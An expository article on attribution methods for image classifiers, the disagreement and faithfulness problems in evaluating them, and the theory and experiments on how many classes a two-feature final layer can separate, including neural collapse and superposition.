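# Two-feature classifiers and networks with known logic as tests of explanation methods

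## Features, pooling and what an explanation is meant to show

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "hen" or "barbell". Most current classifiers are neural networks. They learn millions of numerical weights from labelled examples, and nobody can tell from those weights why a picture got its label. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reason. The most common are attribution methods, which give each element of the input, such as a pixel, a number for its contribution to the output. Software then displays these numbers over the picture as a heat map.

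Such a map is hard to check because we don't know the logic of an ordinary network. Some researchers have therefore worked with networks whose logic they know beforehand, at least in part. A classifier that decides from only two numbers is close to the simplest such case, since anyone can plot its last step in two dimensions.

### From picture to label

Image classifiers are usually convolutional networks, which begin with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values underneath by its weights and adds up the products. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative total with zero. The output is a response map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply their own filters to the previous layer's maps. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional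 Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that a trained network's filters responded to corners and edges in the second layer, dog faces in the fourth, and whole objects such as keyboards in the fifth.

The network then has to turn these maps into a decision. Zeiler and Fergus's network unrolled its last 256 maps, each 6 by 6, into 9,216 numbers and fed them to fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed a much cruder method, global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean, so 256 maps would become 256 numbers. This step has no weights to learn, so it can't overfit. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the paper's network had an error rate of 10.41% with average pooling and 11.59% with a fully connected layer instead. Global maximum pooling keeps each map's largest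 response instead of the mean.

If a filter's responses at four positions are 0, 0, 2 and 6, average pooling gives 2 and maximum pooling gives 6. Neither result depends on the order of the responses, so pooling discards the pattern's position. If the third response rises from 2 to 3, the average rises to 2.25 but the maximum stays at 6. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues argued in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) that average pooling therefore encourages a network to respond to the whole of an object, while with maximum pooling a response to one distinctive part is enough. In their comparison on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the two methods classified about equally well (35.0% error with average pooling and 35.6% with maximum pooling), and average pooling was slightly better for locating objects (56.4% error against 57.8%).

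A number that the network computes from the input and passes to its final decision layer is a feature. If it comes from averaging or maximising one filter's responses over the whole image, it is a pooled feature. The count of features is the feature dimension, d. Write the features as a list h = (h_1, …, h_d). The final layer holds, for each class k, a list of d weights w_k and a constant b_k, and from these it computes the class's score, or logit:

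z_k = w_k·h + b_k

The dot means: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax preserves order, so the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The most useful difference is the logit gap, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. It is positive exactly when the network classifies the input correctly.

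Zhou and colleagues' networks had d = 1,024. With d = 2, the network reduces an image of tens of thousands of pixel values to a point in a plane before the final layer. If three classes have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and no constants, an image with features (2, 1) has logits of 2, 1 and −3, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Any two classes j and k tie where (w_j − w_k)·h + b_j − b_k = 0, which is the equation of a straight line, so the final layer divides the plane into straight-edged regions, with at most one per class. The filters can still be complex. Fifty layers may come before the two pooled features, and a plot of the plane doesn't show how those layers computed an image's position.

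### The attribution methods

Here f(x) is the output under study, usually one class's logit, x_i is one element of the input, and x′ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", often a black image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

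One small function shows how far the methods differ. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, considered a network with two inputs and the output 1 − max(0, 1 − x_1 − x_2). For positive inputs, the output rises with their sum until it reaches 1, then stays there. With a baseline of (0, 0) and both inputs set to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, although either input alone would have been enough.

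The **gradient** method gives each input element x_i the attribution |∂f/∂x_i|, which is how fast the output changes when only that element changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers as the saliency map. In the example, the output is constant around (1, 1), so both inputs get zero.

**Input times gradient** assigns each input the attribution x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which scales the rate of change by the input's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains how this differs from the gradient alone with a model of future capital, 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment higher. If 1,000 goes into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100, and the order reverses.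 Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much an extra unit of each investment would add, while the product measures how much each investment contributed to the total. In Shrikumar and colleagues' example, the product is again zero for both inputs.

**Occlusion** scores each input x_i by the drop in output when x_i is set to the baseline, f(x) − f(x with x_i set to the baseline). Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but left its ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". In the two-input example, occlusion gives both inputs zero because either input alone keeps the output at 1. Two other methods give the same result.

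**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiply by the distance travelled:

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so each input gets ½.

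**Shapley values.** The idea comes from game theory: switch the elements from baseline to actual value one at a time, note how much the output moves at each switch, and average over every possible order. For n elements,

φ_i = Σ_S [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of elements without i, s is the size of S, and f(S) is the output with the elements of S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. In the example, whichever input comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, which averages to ½ each. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the method popular as SHAP, with a different treatment of missing elements: SHAP averages over values they might have taken. Exact computation is hopeless for images, since the number of orders explodes, and software relies on sampling or approximation.

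**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, grey out random patches of the image, record the outputs, and fit a linear model to them. If s_i is 1 when patch i is visible and 0 when it is grey, LIME looks for the model g(s) = c + Σ_i a_i·s_i that minimises

Σ_s π(s) · [f(s) − g(s)]² + Ω(g)

and reports the coefficients a_i. The weight π(s) is larger for versions close to the original image, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of patches in the explanation small. The choice of π matters. With all four on-off patterns of the two-input example and no penalty, equal weights give each input ½; if the weight halves with every input removed, each gets ⅓. Lundberg and Lee worked out the particular weighting under which the fit returns Shapley values, and that version is known as Kernel SHAP.

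**DeepLIFT**, by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on the input and on the baseline and passes the difference in output back layer by layer. The attribution to feature i is (x_i − x′_i) · m_i, where x_i and x′_i are its values in the input and the baseline. The multiplier m_i is computed with the chain rule, but the slope of each nonlinear step a is replaced by [a(t) − a(t′)]/(t − t′), where t and t′ are the values entering that step for the input and the baseline. Each input in the example gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different attributions, because the result depends on how the network is wired.

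**Class activation maps.** These need a network with average pooling and one linear layer after it. If A_j(u, v) is the response of filter j at position (u, v), and w_kj is the weight of feature j for class k, then Zhou and colleagues' map is

M_k(u, v) = Σ_j w_kj · A_j(u, v)

that is, the response maps added together with the final layer's own weights. The average of M_k over all positions, plus b_k, is the logit itself, so the map is a breakdown of the score by location.

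**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted the same kind of map without the restriction on architecture. Rebuilding the well-known network VGG-16 with average pooling had raised its classification errors from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM replaces the final layer's weights with gradients averaged over the Z positions of the map, and keeps only positive totals:

α_kj = (1/Z) Σ_uv ∂z_k/∂A_j(u, v), and the map is max(0, Σ_j α_kj · A_j(u, v))

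Grad-CAM reduces to the positive part of the class activation map, up to a constant factor, on a network with average pooling and a single linear layer.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. The team also ranked all pixels by integrated gradients and by SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The rank correlation was 0.001, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. On the same network, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score whole patches, had a correlation of 0.90. Some of that gap is probably noise, because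 the pixel rankings include tens of thousands of pixels, many with scores near zero.

Some of the disagreement also arises because the methods measure different quantities. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants with seven inputs per person, Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity to a small change and the second measures contribution to the total, the same distinction as in Ancona and colleagues' investment example. A user who knows which quantity they want can ignore the disagreement between the pairs.

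Explanation methods can disagree even when the function is known. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x_1, x_2) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. The output is 1 higher than at the baseline, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both divide that 1 between the inputs. Integrated gradients give all of it to x_1, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. Occlusion gives 1 to each, which is twice the total. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either of the first two answers somewhat subjective. Readers can at least compare these answers with the function, which a user looking at two heat maps from a trained network with millions of weights cannot do. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they settled such conflicts, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

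One response is to train models so that explanation methods disagree less. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that engineers can adjust during training. This spares users conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect what the model actually uses. They regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Looking at a heat map to see whether the map for "dog" highlights the dog does not separate the two properties.

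*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, explains why people can't tell whether an explanation is correct just by looking at it. If the map for a photo of a dog highlights the background, either the classifier relies on the background and the method has revealed a real flaw, or the classifier relies on the dog and the method has failed. If the map highlights the dog, either the classifier and the method are both working properly, or the classifier relies on the background and the method has failed to show this. A viewer who trusts sensible-looking maps and distrusts odd ones can therefore be wrong about both kinds.

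Networks rely on things that people would not. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model still gave the same answer 64.0% of the time. A faithful explanation of those answers would give the question little weight, but a human annotator would mark that explanation wrong because a person needs the question to answer.

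Automatic scores do not rely on human judgment, but they can measure a method's resemblance to the scoring test as much as its faithfulness. These tests usually alter the elements that a method ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Ju and colleagues scored three attribution methods for text this way. When they deleted the top-ranked words, a method that itself deletes words came first. When they replaced the words with likely substitutes, a method based on likely substitutes came first. The third method trailed in both tests but won when they adopted its technique of padding out the unimportant words. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier found no empirical test that could distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty model, and side effects of feeding the model altered images. Nearly a decade later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)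 still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### What can be known in advance

Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tests in which the correct explanation, the ground truth, is known before the method runs. These tests differ in which of three things researchers fix in advance.

Researchers can fix the rule behind the data by generating pictures and labelling them by that rule, for instance "class A if there is a red square". DFKI, the German research centre behind Dembinsky and colleagues' review, lists many variants in its online catalogue of evaluation methods, including mosaics in which only one tile is relevant to the label and pictures with a planted trigger that changes the prediction. These tests all rely on the assumption that a network with accurate predictions has learned the intended rule, but it may not have. Many equally accurate models can use different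 information (the Rashomon effect). If the red squares also happen to be the largest shapes, for example, a network can score perfectly using size alone. A map that faithfully showed what the network used would then fail the test.

Researchers can know the final decision rule of a network with pooled features and one linear layer. Feature j adds exactly w_kj·h_j to the logit of class k, and (w_kj − w_mj)·h_j to the difference between the logits of classes k and m. With d = 2, there are two such terms plus the constants, and anyone can check the attribution given to each feature against its term. But if the filters are learned, we still don't know what in the image produced the features.

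Alternatively, researchers can know the whole computation, from pixels to logits, because the network is small enough to write out as a formula or because a person or a compiler set every weight (a hand-built network). They then know which pixels can change the output. But these networks are less realistic, and a method may do well on an artificial network and badly on a trained one. Even complete knowledge of a function does not always determine how to divide credit among its inputs, as min(x_1, x_2) shows. It does expose clearer errors, such as a high score for a pixel that the function ignores, or scores of zero for both inputs of a two-input function.

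A test can involve any combination of these kinds of knowledge. With a hand-built network that runs on generated pictures, researchers know both the rule behind the data and the network's computation. With a trained two-feature classifier of ordinary photographs, they know only what the final layer computes.

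## How many classes two features can separate in theory

Two features can separate any number of classes. For every K, there is a final layer that gives each of K classes its own region of the plane, where that class has the highest logit. The regions get thinner as K grows, so an image's two feature values have to be more precise for it to be classified correctly. The calculations below assume that the earlier layers can map an image to any point in the plane, which may not be true of real filters.

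### Classes at the corners of a polygon

Give class k the weights

w_k = (cos(2πk/K), sin(2πk/K))

and set the constants b_k, known as biases, to zero. The K weight vectors all have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular polygon. If an image's feature vector has length r and direction θ, its logit for class k is r·cos(θ − 2πk/K). The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the class whose corner is closest in direction wins. Each class therefore has a wedge of the plane 360/K degrees wide.

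Now take an image whose features point exactly at its own class's corner, with r = 1. The correct logit is 1, and the two neighbouring classes tie for second place with cos(2π/K). The logit gap is

g = 1 − cos(2π/K)

which is above zero for every K. For large K it is close to 2π²/K², so ten times as many classes make the gap about a hundred times smaller.

A small gap means an unsure network, unless the features are long. Multiplying both features by r multiplies every difference between logits by r, and softmax then gives the correct class a probability of

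p = 1 / (1 + 2·exp(−r·g) + …)

The 2 stands for the two neighbours, and the terms from classes further round the polygon are negligible at high confidence. For p = 0.99, r·g must be ln 198, or about 5.29.

| Classes | Logit gap at length 1 | Feature length for 99% confidence | Largest tolerable error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.191 | 28 | 18° |
| 100 | 0.00197 | 2,680 | 1.8° |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 268,000 | 0.18° |

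Longer feature vectors raise the classifier's confidence but do not widen the wedge of directions assigned to each class. With 1,000 classes, an image whose direction is 0.2 degrees off the centre of its class's wedge still gets a neighbouring class's label.

The same formula turns up in face recognition, where every person is a class. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, proposed a training method in which the correct class has to lead every other class by a fixed margin. They worked out how large that margin can be, and for two features and evenly spread weights the limit is 1 − cos(2π/K). They also derived a minimum feature length for a target probability p, whatever the number of features:

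r ≥ ((K − 1)/K) · ln((K − 1)·p/(1 − p))

A network can reach this minimum length only if it has at least K − 1 features. For 99% confidence, the minimum is 6.1 for ten classes, which requires at least nine features, and 11.5 for 1,000 classes, which requires at least 999. With only two features, the length must be about 4.5 times as great for ten classes and about 23,000 times as great for 1,000. Wang and colleagues fixed the length at 64 in their full-size networks. With two features, that length would allow 99% confidence for at most 15 classes.

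### Biases, and features that are never negative

With biases, a single feature x is enough for any number of classes. Let

z_k = 2kx − k², for k = 1, 2, …, K

This equals x² − (x − k)². The x² term is the same for every class, so the class whose number k is closest to x has the highest logit. At x = k, the correct class's logit is exactly 1 above the next highest, however many classes there are. But the feature has to range up to K and the weights up to 2K, so both ranges grow with K.

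Without biases, one feature can separate only two classes. Each logit is w_k·x, so the class with the largest weight wins when x is positive and the class with the smallest weight wins when x is negative. If x is a feature pooled after a ReLU, it is never negative, so only one class can win.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, explain the general rule, which they credit to Demeter and colleagues. Without biases, a class can't have a higher logit than every other class if its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, the shape a rubber band stretched around them would enclose. Such a vector is a weighted average of the others, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. With one feature, the hull is a line segment, so only the two classes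 at its ends can have the highest logit, but with two features it can be a polygon with any number of corners, each a class that can.

Without biases, three classes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have logits that always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or more. A fourth class with weights (0, 0) always has a logit of 0, so it never wins outright. If the fourth class is given a bias of 1, it wins inside a triangle around the origin where the other three logits are all below 1. The winning class then depends on the length of the feature vector as well as its direction.

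This problem seems to become less common with more features. Grivas and colleagues searched 150 language and translation models, which choose among tens of thousands of word fragments using a few hundred to about a thousand features. Only 13 of the models had fragments that could never get the highest score, and most of those fragments were rare and noisy.

When the features are pooled after a ReLU, neither can be negative, so every image lands in the upper right quarter of the plane. A regular ten-sided polygon with one corner on the horizontal axis has only three corners there. Spacing ten classes evenly along the quarter circle leaves 10 degrees between neighbours and a gap of 1 − cos 10°, or 0.015, less than a tenth of the gap on the full circle. The length needed for 99% confidence rises from 28 to about 350.

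Biases remove this restriction. If the polygon weights stay the same and each bias is b_k = −w_k·c for a chosen centre c, the logit becomes w_k·(h − c). This moves the polygon's centre from the origin to c. With c = (1, 1), the circle of radius 1 around c contains no negative features, and the gap is again 0.191.

Biases also allow layouts that need much smaller features than a polygon does. For any K distinct points c_k in the plane, we can set w_k = 2c_k and b_k = −|c_k|². As with the single feature above, the class with the closest point wins, and the gap at c_k is the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. A 32 by 32 square grid can hold 1,000 classes. A spacing of about 2.45 gives 99% confidence at every point, and if the grid is centred on the origin, its corners are only about 54 from it. The weights are longer than 1 here, up to about 107, but a polygon with weights of that length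 would still need features about 2,500 long. The grid can use smaller features because its points fill an area instead of lying only around the edge.

### Any one class, but not every group

A final layer with two features can separate any one of its classes from the rest, but it can't separate most groups of classes. Suppose ten classes sit at the corners of a polygon, and a second linear output must be positive for some of them, such as the animals, and negative for the rest. This output divides the plane with one straight line, which can only cut off a run of neighbouring corners. The run can start at any of the ten corners and have any of nine lengths, which gives 90 splits. The line can also leave all ten corners on the positive side or all ten on the negative side, for a total of 92 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible splits. Of the 45 pairs of classes, only the ten pairs of neighbours can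 be separated from the rest.

Moving the classes around doesn't help. The number is 92 for any ten points in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, proved the count and traced the idea of the proof back to the Swiss mathematician Schläfli. For N points and d features, with an offset so that the dividing line need not pass through the origin, the number of possible splits is

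2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Ten points in the plane give 2·(1 + 9 + 36) = 92.

The proof adds the points one by one. A line can split nine points in 74 ways. For 18 of these splits, the line can pass exactly through the tenth point, and moving it slightly to either side puts that point in either group, so each of the 18 becomes two splits. In the other 56, the tenth point can go on only one side, so ten points have 74 + 18 = 92 splits. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that a linear output with d features can make every possible split of up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of the possible splits of 2(d + 1) points. With two features, those limits are three and six points. Ten classes would need nine features for every grouping to be possible.

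Small groups of labels need far fewer features. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (Grivas, Vergari and Lopez, 2023) studies classifiers that can attach several labels to one input. It proves that 2k + 1 features without biases are enough to output every combination of up to k labels, however many labels there are, if the designer picks suitable weights. An offset can replace one of those features, so two features and an offset are enough to output any single class, as with the polygon, and four features and an offset are enough for any pair. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites a matching lower limit. With at least 3k + 1 items, no smaller number of features can single out every group of k.

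*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves that 2k features are enough for a final softmax layer to treat any k classes as equally likely and rule out the rest. A language model should do this when several next words are equally plausible. For pairs, the result relies on the existence of four-dimensional solids with any number of corners in which an edge joins every two corners. In the plane, only the triangle has that property. If the classes are placed at the corners of a decagon, a feature vector midway between two neighbouring corners splits the probability evenly between their classes, but no feature vector can do that for two opposite corners.

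As with the polygon, the classes may be separable only by a tiny margin. For pairs among 1,000 items, Bangachev and colleagues could guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ with five features, for vectors of length 1. They also showed that a margin close to the best achievable in any dimension, about 1/(2√k), requires a number of features proportional to k·log(n/k), where n is the number of items and k is the number in each subset. That number of features is still modest for a large collection.

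Their work was partly an answer to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025), which studied search systems that turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to the query. The number of dimensions limits which sets of documents such a system can return, and leading models failed on a test of very simple queries that Weller and colleagues designed around this limit. But such failures can have causes other than too few dimensions. One classifier of medical records in Grivas and colleagues' experiments had 8,921 labels and 50 features, and no input could make it output a particular combination of seven labels. Their theorem shows that 15 features would have been enough with suitable weights, so the cause was the weights learned in training.

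### Neural collapse

The polygon is a designer's solution, and training might end up somewhere else entirely. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a striking regularity in networks that continue training after they already fit their training images, and named it neural collapse. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, describe it as four things happening together:

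- The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means end up equally far from their common centre and from one another, as far apart as possible. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean.
- The final layer in effect picks the class with the closest mean.

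To explain this, theorists usually ignore the layers before the last one and treat the features of every training image as numbers they can choose freely, reasoning that a very large network can produce almost any features. In this setting, Zhu and colleagues studied the standard training loss, cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p for the correct class, together with a penalty on large weights and features. They proved that the simplex arrangements are the only minima and that every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, with a downhill direction. The free choice of features is a strong assumption, and the result applies only to training images. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that ordinary training rarely reaches full collapse.

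A regular simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, so two features can fit at most a triangle. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out what replaces the simplex when there are too many classes for a simplex to fit. They dropped the biases, fixed every weight vector and feature vector at length 1, and divided the logits by a temperature τ. Dividing by τ has the same effect as multiplying the features by 1/τ, so a low temperature corresponds to the long features in the table above. As τ approaches zero, minimising the loss reduces to the simpler problem of making the smallest logit gap in the training set as large as possible.

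Jiang and colleagues proved that the weight vectors solving this problem form what they call a softmax code, an arrangement of K points on the unit sphere that makes the smallest one-vs-rest distance as large as possible. A class's one-vs-rest distance is the distance from its weight vector to the convex hull of all the others.

That distance is also the largest logit gap that any feature vector of length 1 can give the class. A feature vector reaches this gap only if it points in the direction from the hull's nearest point to w_k. On a polygon with more than three corners, the nearest point is the midpoint between the two neighbouring corners, and its distance from w_k is 1 − cos(2π/K), the same gap as before. Jiang and colleagues proved that with two features the softmax code is always a regular polygon, and that the features of each class coincide with its weight vector. So no other arrangement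 of unit vectors without biases can have larger gaps than those in the table. The grid is exempt from this limit only because it has biases and weights of different lengths.

The theorem does not determine which class goes to which corner. There are 181,440 ways to arrange ten classes around a decagon, not counting rotations and reflections, and all have the same gap. For real images the order can matter, because some classes look alike.

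For other numbers of features, the best distance ρ usually has no simple formula, but Jiang and colleagues bound it from both sides:

½·[√π·Γ((d+1)/2) / (K·Γ(d/2+1))]^(2/(d−1)) ≤ ρ ≤ 2·[2√π·Γ((d+1)/2) / (K·Γ(d/2))]^(1/(d−1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With d = 2 the bounds reduce to π²/(8K²) and 2π/K. For ten classes these are 0.012 and 0.63, a wide range around the true gap of 0.191. Like the lower bound, the true gap falls as 1/K². The lower bound falls more slowly when there are more features, so the best gap falls no faster than 1/K with three features and no faster than 1/K^(1/5) with eleven.

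The lower bound implies that the number of features needed for a fixed gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. For a gap of 0.25, the bound guarantees that 23 features are enough for 1,000 classes and 44 for a million. With two features, at most eight classes can have that gap. Jiang and colleagues see this logarithmic growth as a justification for face recognition systems that distinguish millions of people with around 512 features.

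Exact answers are known for a middle range, where K is between d + 2 and 2d. Jiang and colleagues showed that the best one-vs-rest distance in this range is exactly 1, and that any K of the 2d points at +1 and −1 on the axes achieve it. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) later found all the solutions in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* by showing that an arrangement is a softmax code exactly when no two weight vectors are less than 90 degrees apart.

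In one half of the proof, no angle is below 90 degrees, so all the other vectors lie on or beyond the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_k. That plane is at distance 1 from w_k, so the convex hull of the other vectors is at least that far away. The other half uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be divided into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. If the hulls overlap only away from the origin, some class is closer than 1 to the hull of the rest. If they overlap at the origin, any two vectors at an angle θ below 90 degrees bring the distance down to sin θ or less.

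In the plane, this range contains only K = 4, and the solution is a square. The result is more useful for judging how much the gap shrinks as the number of features is reduced to two. Ten classes have a best gap of 1.11 with nine features and 1 with five, so almost halving the number of features reduces the gap only slightly. Going from five features to two reduces the remaining gap by four fifths.

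With more features, there can be several equally good solutions. Six classes in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron plus two opposite points on the remaining axis. Both have a worst gap of 1. Alcala and colleagues proved that cross-entropy still differs between such solutions, and that it is lower for the tetrahedron arrangement at very low temperatures and for the two triangles at very high ones. For more than 2d classes in d dimensions, the general solution is known only in the plane.

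### Storing several signals at once

Polygons also appear in research on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In the best-known example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained a tiny network to compress five input numbers into two and then reconstruct all five. The paper calls the five inputs "features", but in this report the features are the two numbers in the middle. When the inputs were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was zero about 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their weight vectors at the corners of a pentagon.

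Recovering every input is harder than picking a class. The network stores the inputs x_1 to x_5 as the sum h = x_1·w_1 + … + x_5·w_5, and reads each one back as max(0, w_i·h + b). Suppose only the first input is active, with value 1. Then w_i·h is 1 for the first input, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. Setting b = −0.309 makes every reading zero except the first input's.

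When inputs 1 and 3 are both active, with input 2 between them on the pentagon, each partly cancels the other and their readings drop to 0.191. Input 2 receives 0.309 from each, giving it a reading of 0.618. After the same bias is applied, the output wrongly indicates input 2 and misses inputs 1 and 3. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. These errors add little to the training loss only because two inputs are seldom active at once.

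A classifier with one label per image never has to represent two classes at once, and it needs only the order of the logits, not their values. If the classes sit at the corners of a regular polygon with 1,000 corners, an image of one class gives each neighbouring class a logit 0.99998 times the correct class's logit, and the classifier still picks the right class. The same arrangement would be useless for reconstructing 1,000 separate inputs, because an absent input next to an active one would get almost the same value as the active one.

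## What trained networks achieve with very few features

Real networks must learn from examples where to place each image in the plane, and two photographs of the same class rarely get exactly the same features. Two features can separate ten classes of handwritten digits. Photographs are harder to separate, and all the two-feature accuracies below come from tasks with at most six classes.

Researchers reduce the number of features in three ways. They train a network with a narrow final layer, compress the features of a finished wide network, or keep only a few of its features. A good result with one method doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Even if a finished network's 2,048 features can be compressed to 128 with little loss, a network trained with only 128 might have learned less.

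### Ten digits in a plane

In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* (2016), Wen, Zhang and colleagues trained a network with two final features on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had six convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer that turned the last response maps into two numbers. Because this layer can weight every position differently, the two numbers are not pooled features. The network used a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, so the features could be negative and the classes could spread over the whole plane.

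Wen and colleagues plotted the two features for 50,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, and the ten classes formed separate groups in both plots. Leaving out the biases made almost no difference. Two features can therefore separate most of the digits, but the paper gives no accuracy for this network, so we don't know how many it misclassifies.

The groups were also widely spread. For digits this hardly matters, because any point in the right region gets the right label. A face recognition system, however, has to compare photographs of people who were not in its training data, and for that it needs features that vary little from one photograph of a person to the next. Wen and colleagues therefore added a second term to the training loss, which they called centre loss:

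L = −Σ_i ln p_i + (λ/2) · Σ_i |h_i − c_i|²

Here p_i is the probability the network gives to the correct class of image i, h_i is the image's feature vector, and c_i is the centre of its class, a running estimate of the class mean. The first term pushes the classes apart, the second pulls each image towards its class's centre, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term can't work alone, because the network could reduce it to zero by setting all features and centres to zero. With both terms, the digit classes shrank to compact clusters.

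The gains from centre loss were measured on faces, in networks with 512 features. It raised the accuracy of deciding whether two faces belong to the same person from 97.37% to 99.28% on a standard test with photographs, and from 91.1% to 94.9% on a test with videos. The success rate for finding a person among a million distractors rose from 41.9% to 65.2%.

### Photographs and narrow layers

Jiang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with two features on four CIFAR-10 classes: automobiles, trucks, cats and dogs. The best layout for four classes is a square, which leaves three ways to assign the classes to the corners. The team fixed the final layer's weights in each arrangement and trained the rest of the network. With cats opposite dogs and automobiles opposite trucks, the test accuracy was 89.95%. With cats next to dogs, it was 91.90% or 92.13%, depending on the positions of the other two classes.

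A likely reason is that the feature vectors all had length 1, so they lay on a circle. If cats and dogs are at opposite corners, any path between them along the circle crosses the region of a vehicle, and an ambiguous animal image may end up there. When Jiang and colleagues let the network learn the final weights, cats and dogs became neighbours in all five runs. The effect was larger when the team added deer and horses, making six classes. An arrangement that kept similar classes far apart scored 86.37%, while two others scored 91.60% and 91.95%.

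Jiang and colleagues did not train full-width networks on the same four or six classes, so it is uncertain how much accuracy networks lose by using only two features. In Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's experiments (*Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, 2025), a full-width ResNet-18 scored 94.50% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. This is only a rough comparison because cats and dogs, which networks often confuse, make up half of the four-class test but only a fifth of the full one.

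Jiang and colleagues trained a two-feature network on 30 of the 100 image classes in CIFAR-100. When they forced all feature and weight vectors to have length 1, the network spaced its classes evenly around the circle, as the theory of softmax codes predicts. When they used the usual penalty on large weights instead, the class means had different lengths and were unevenly spaced.

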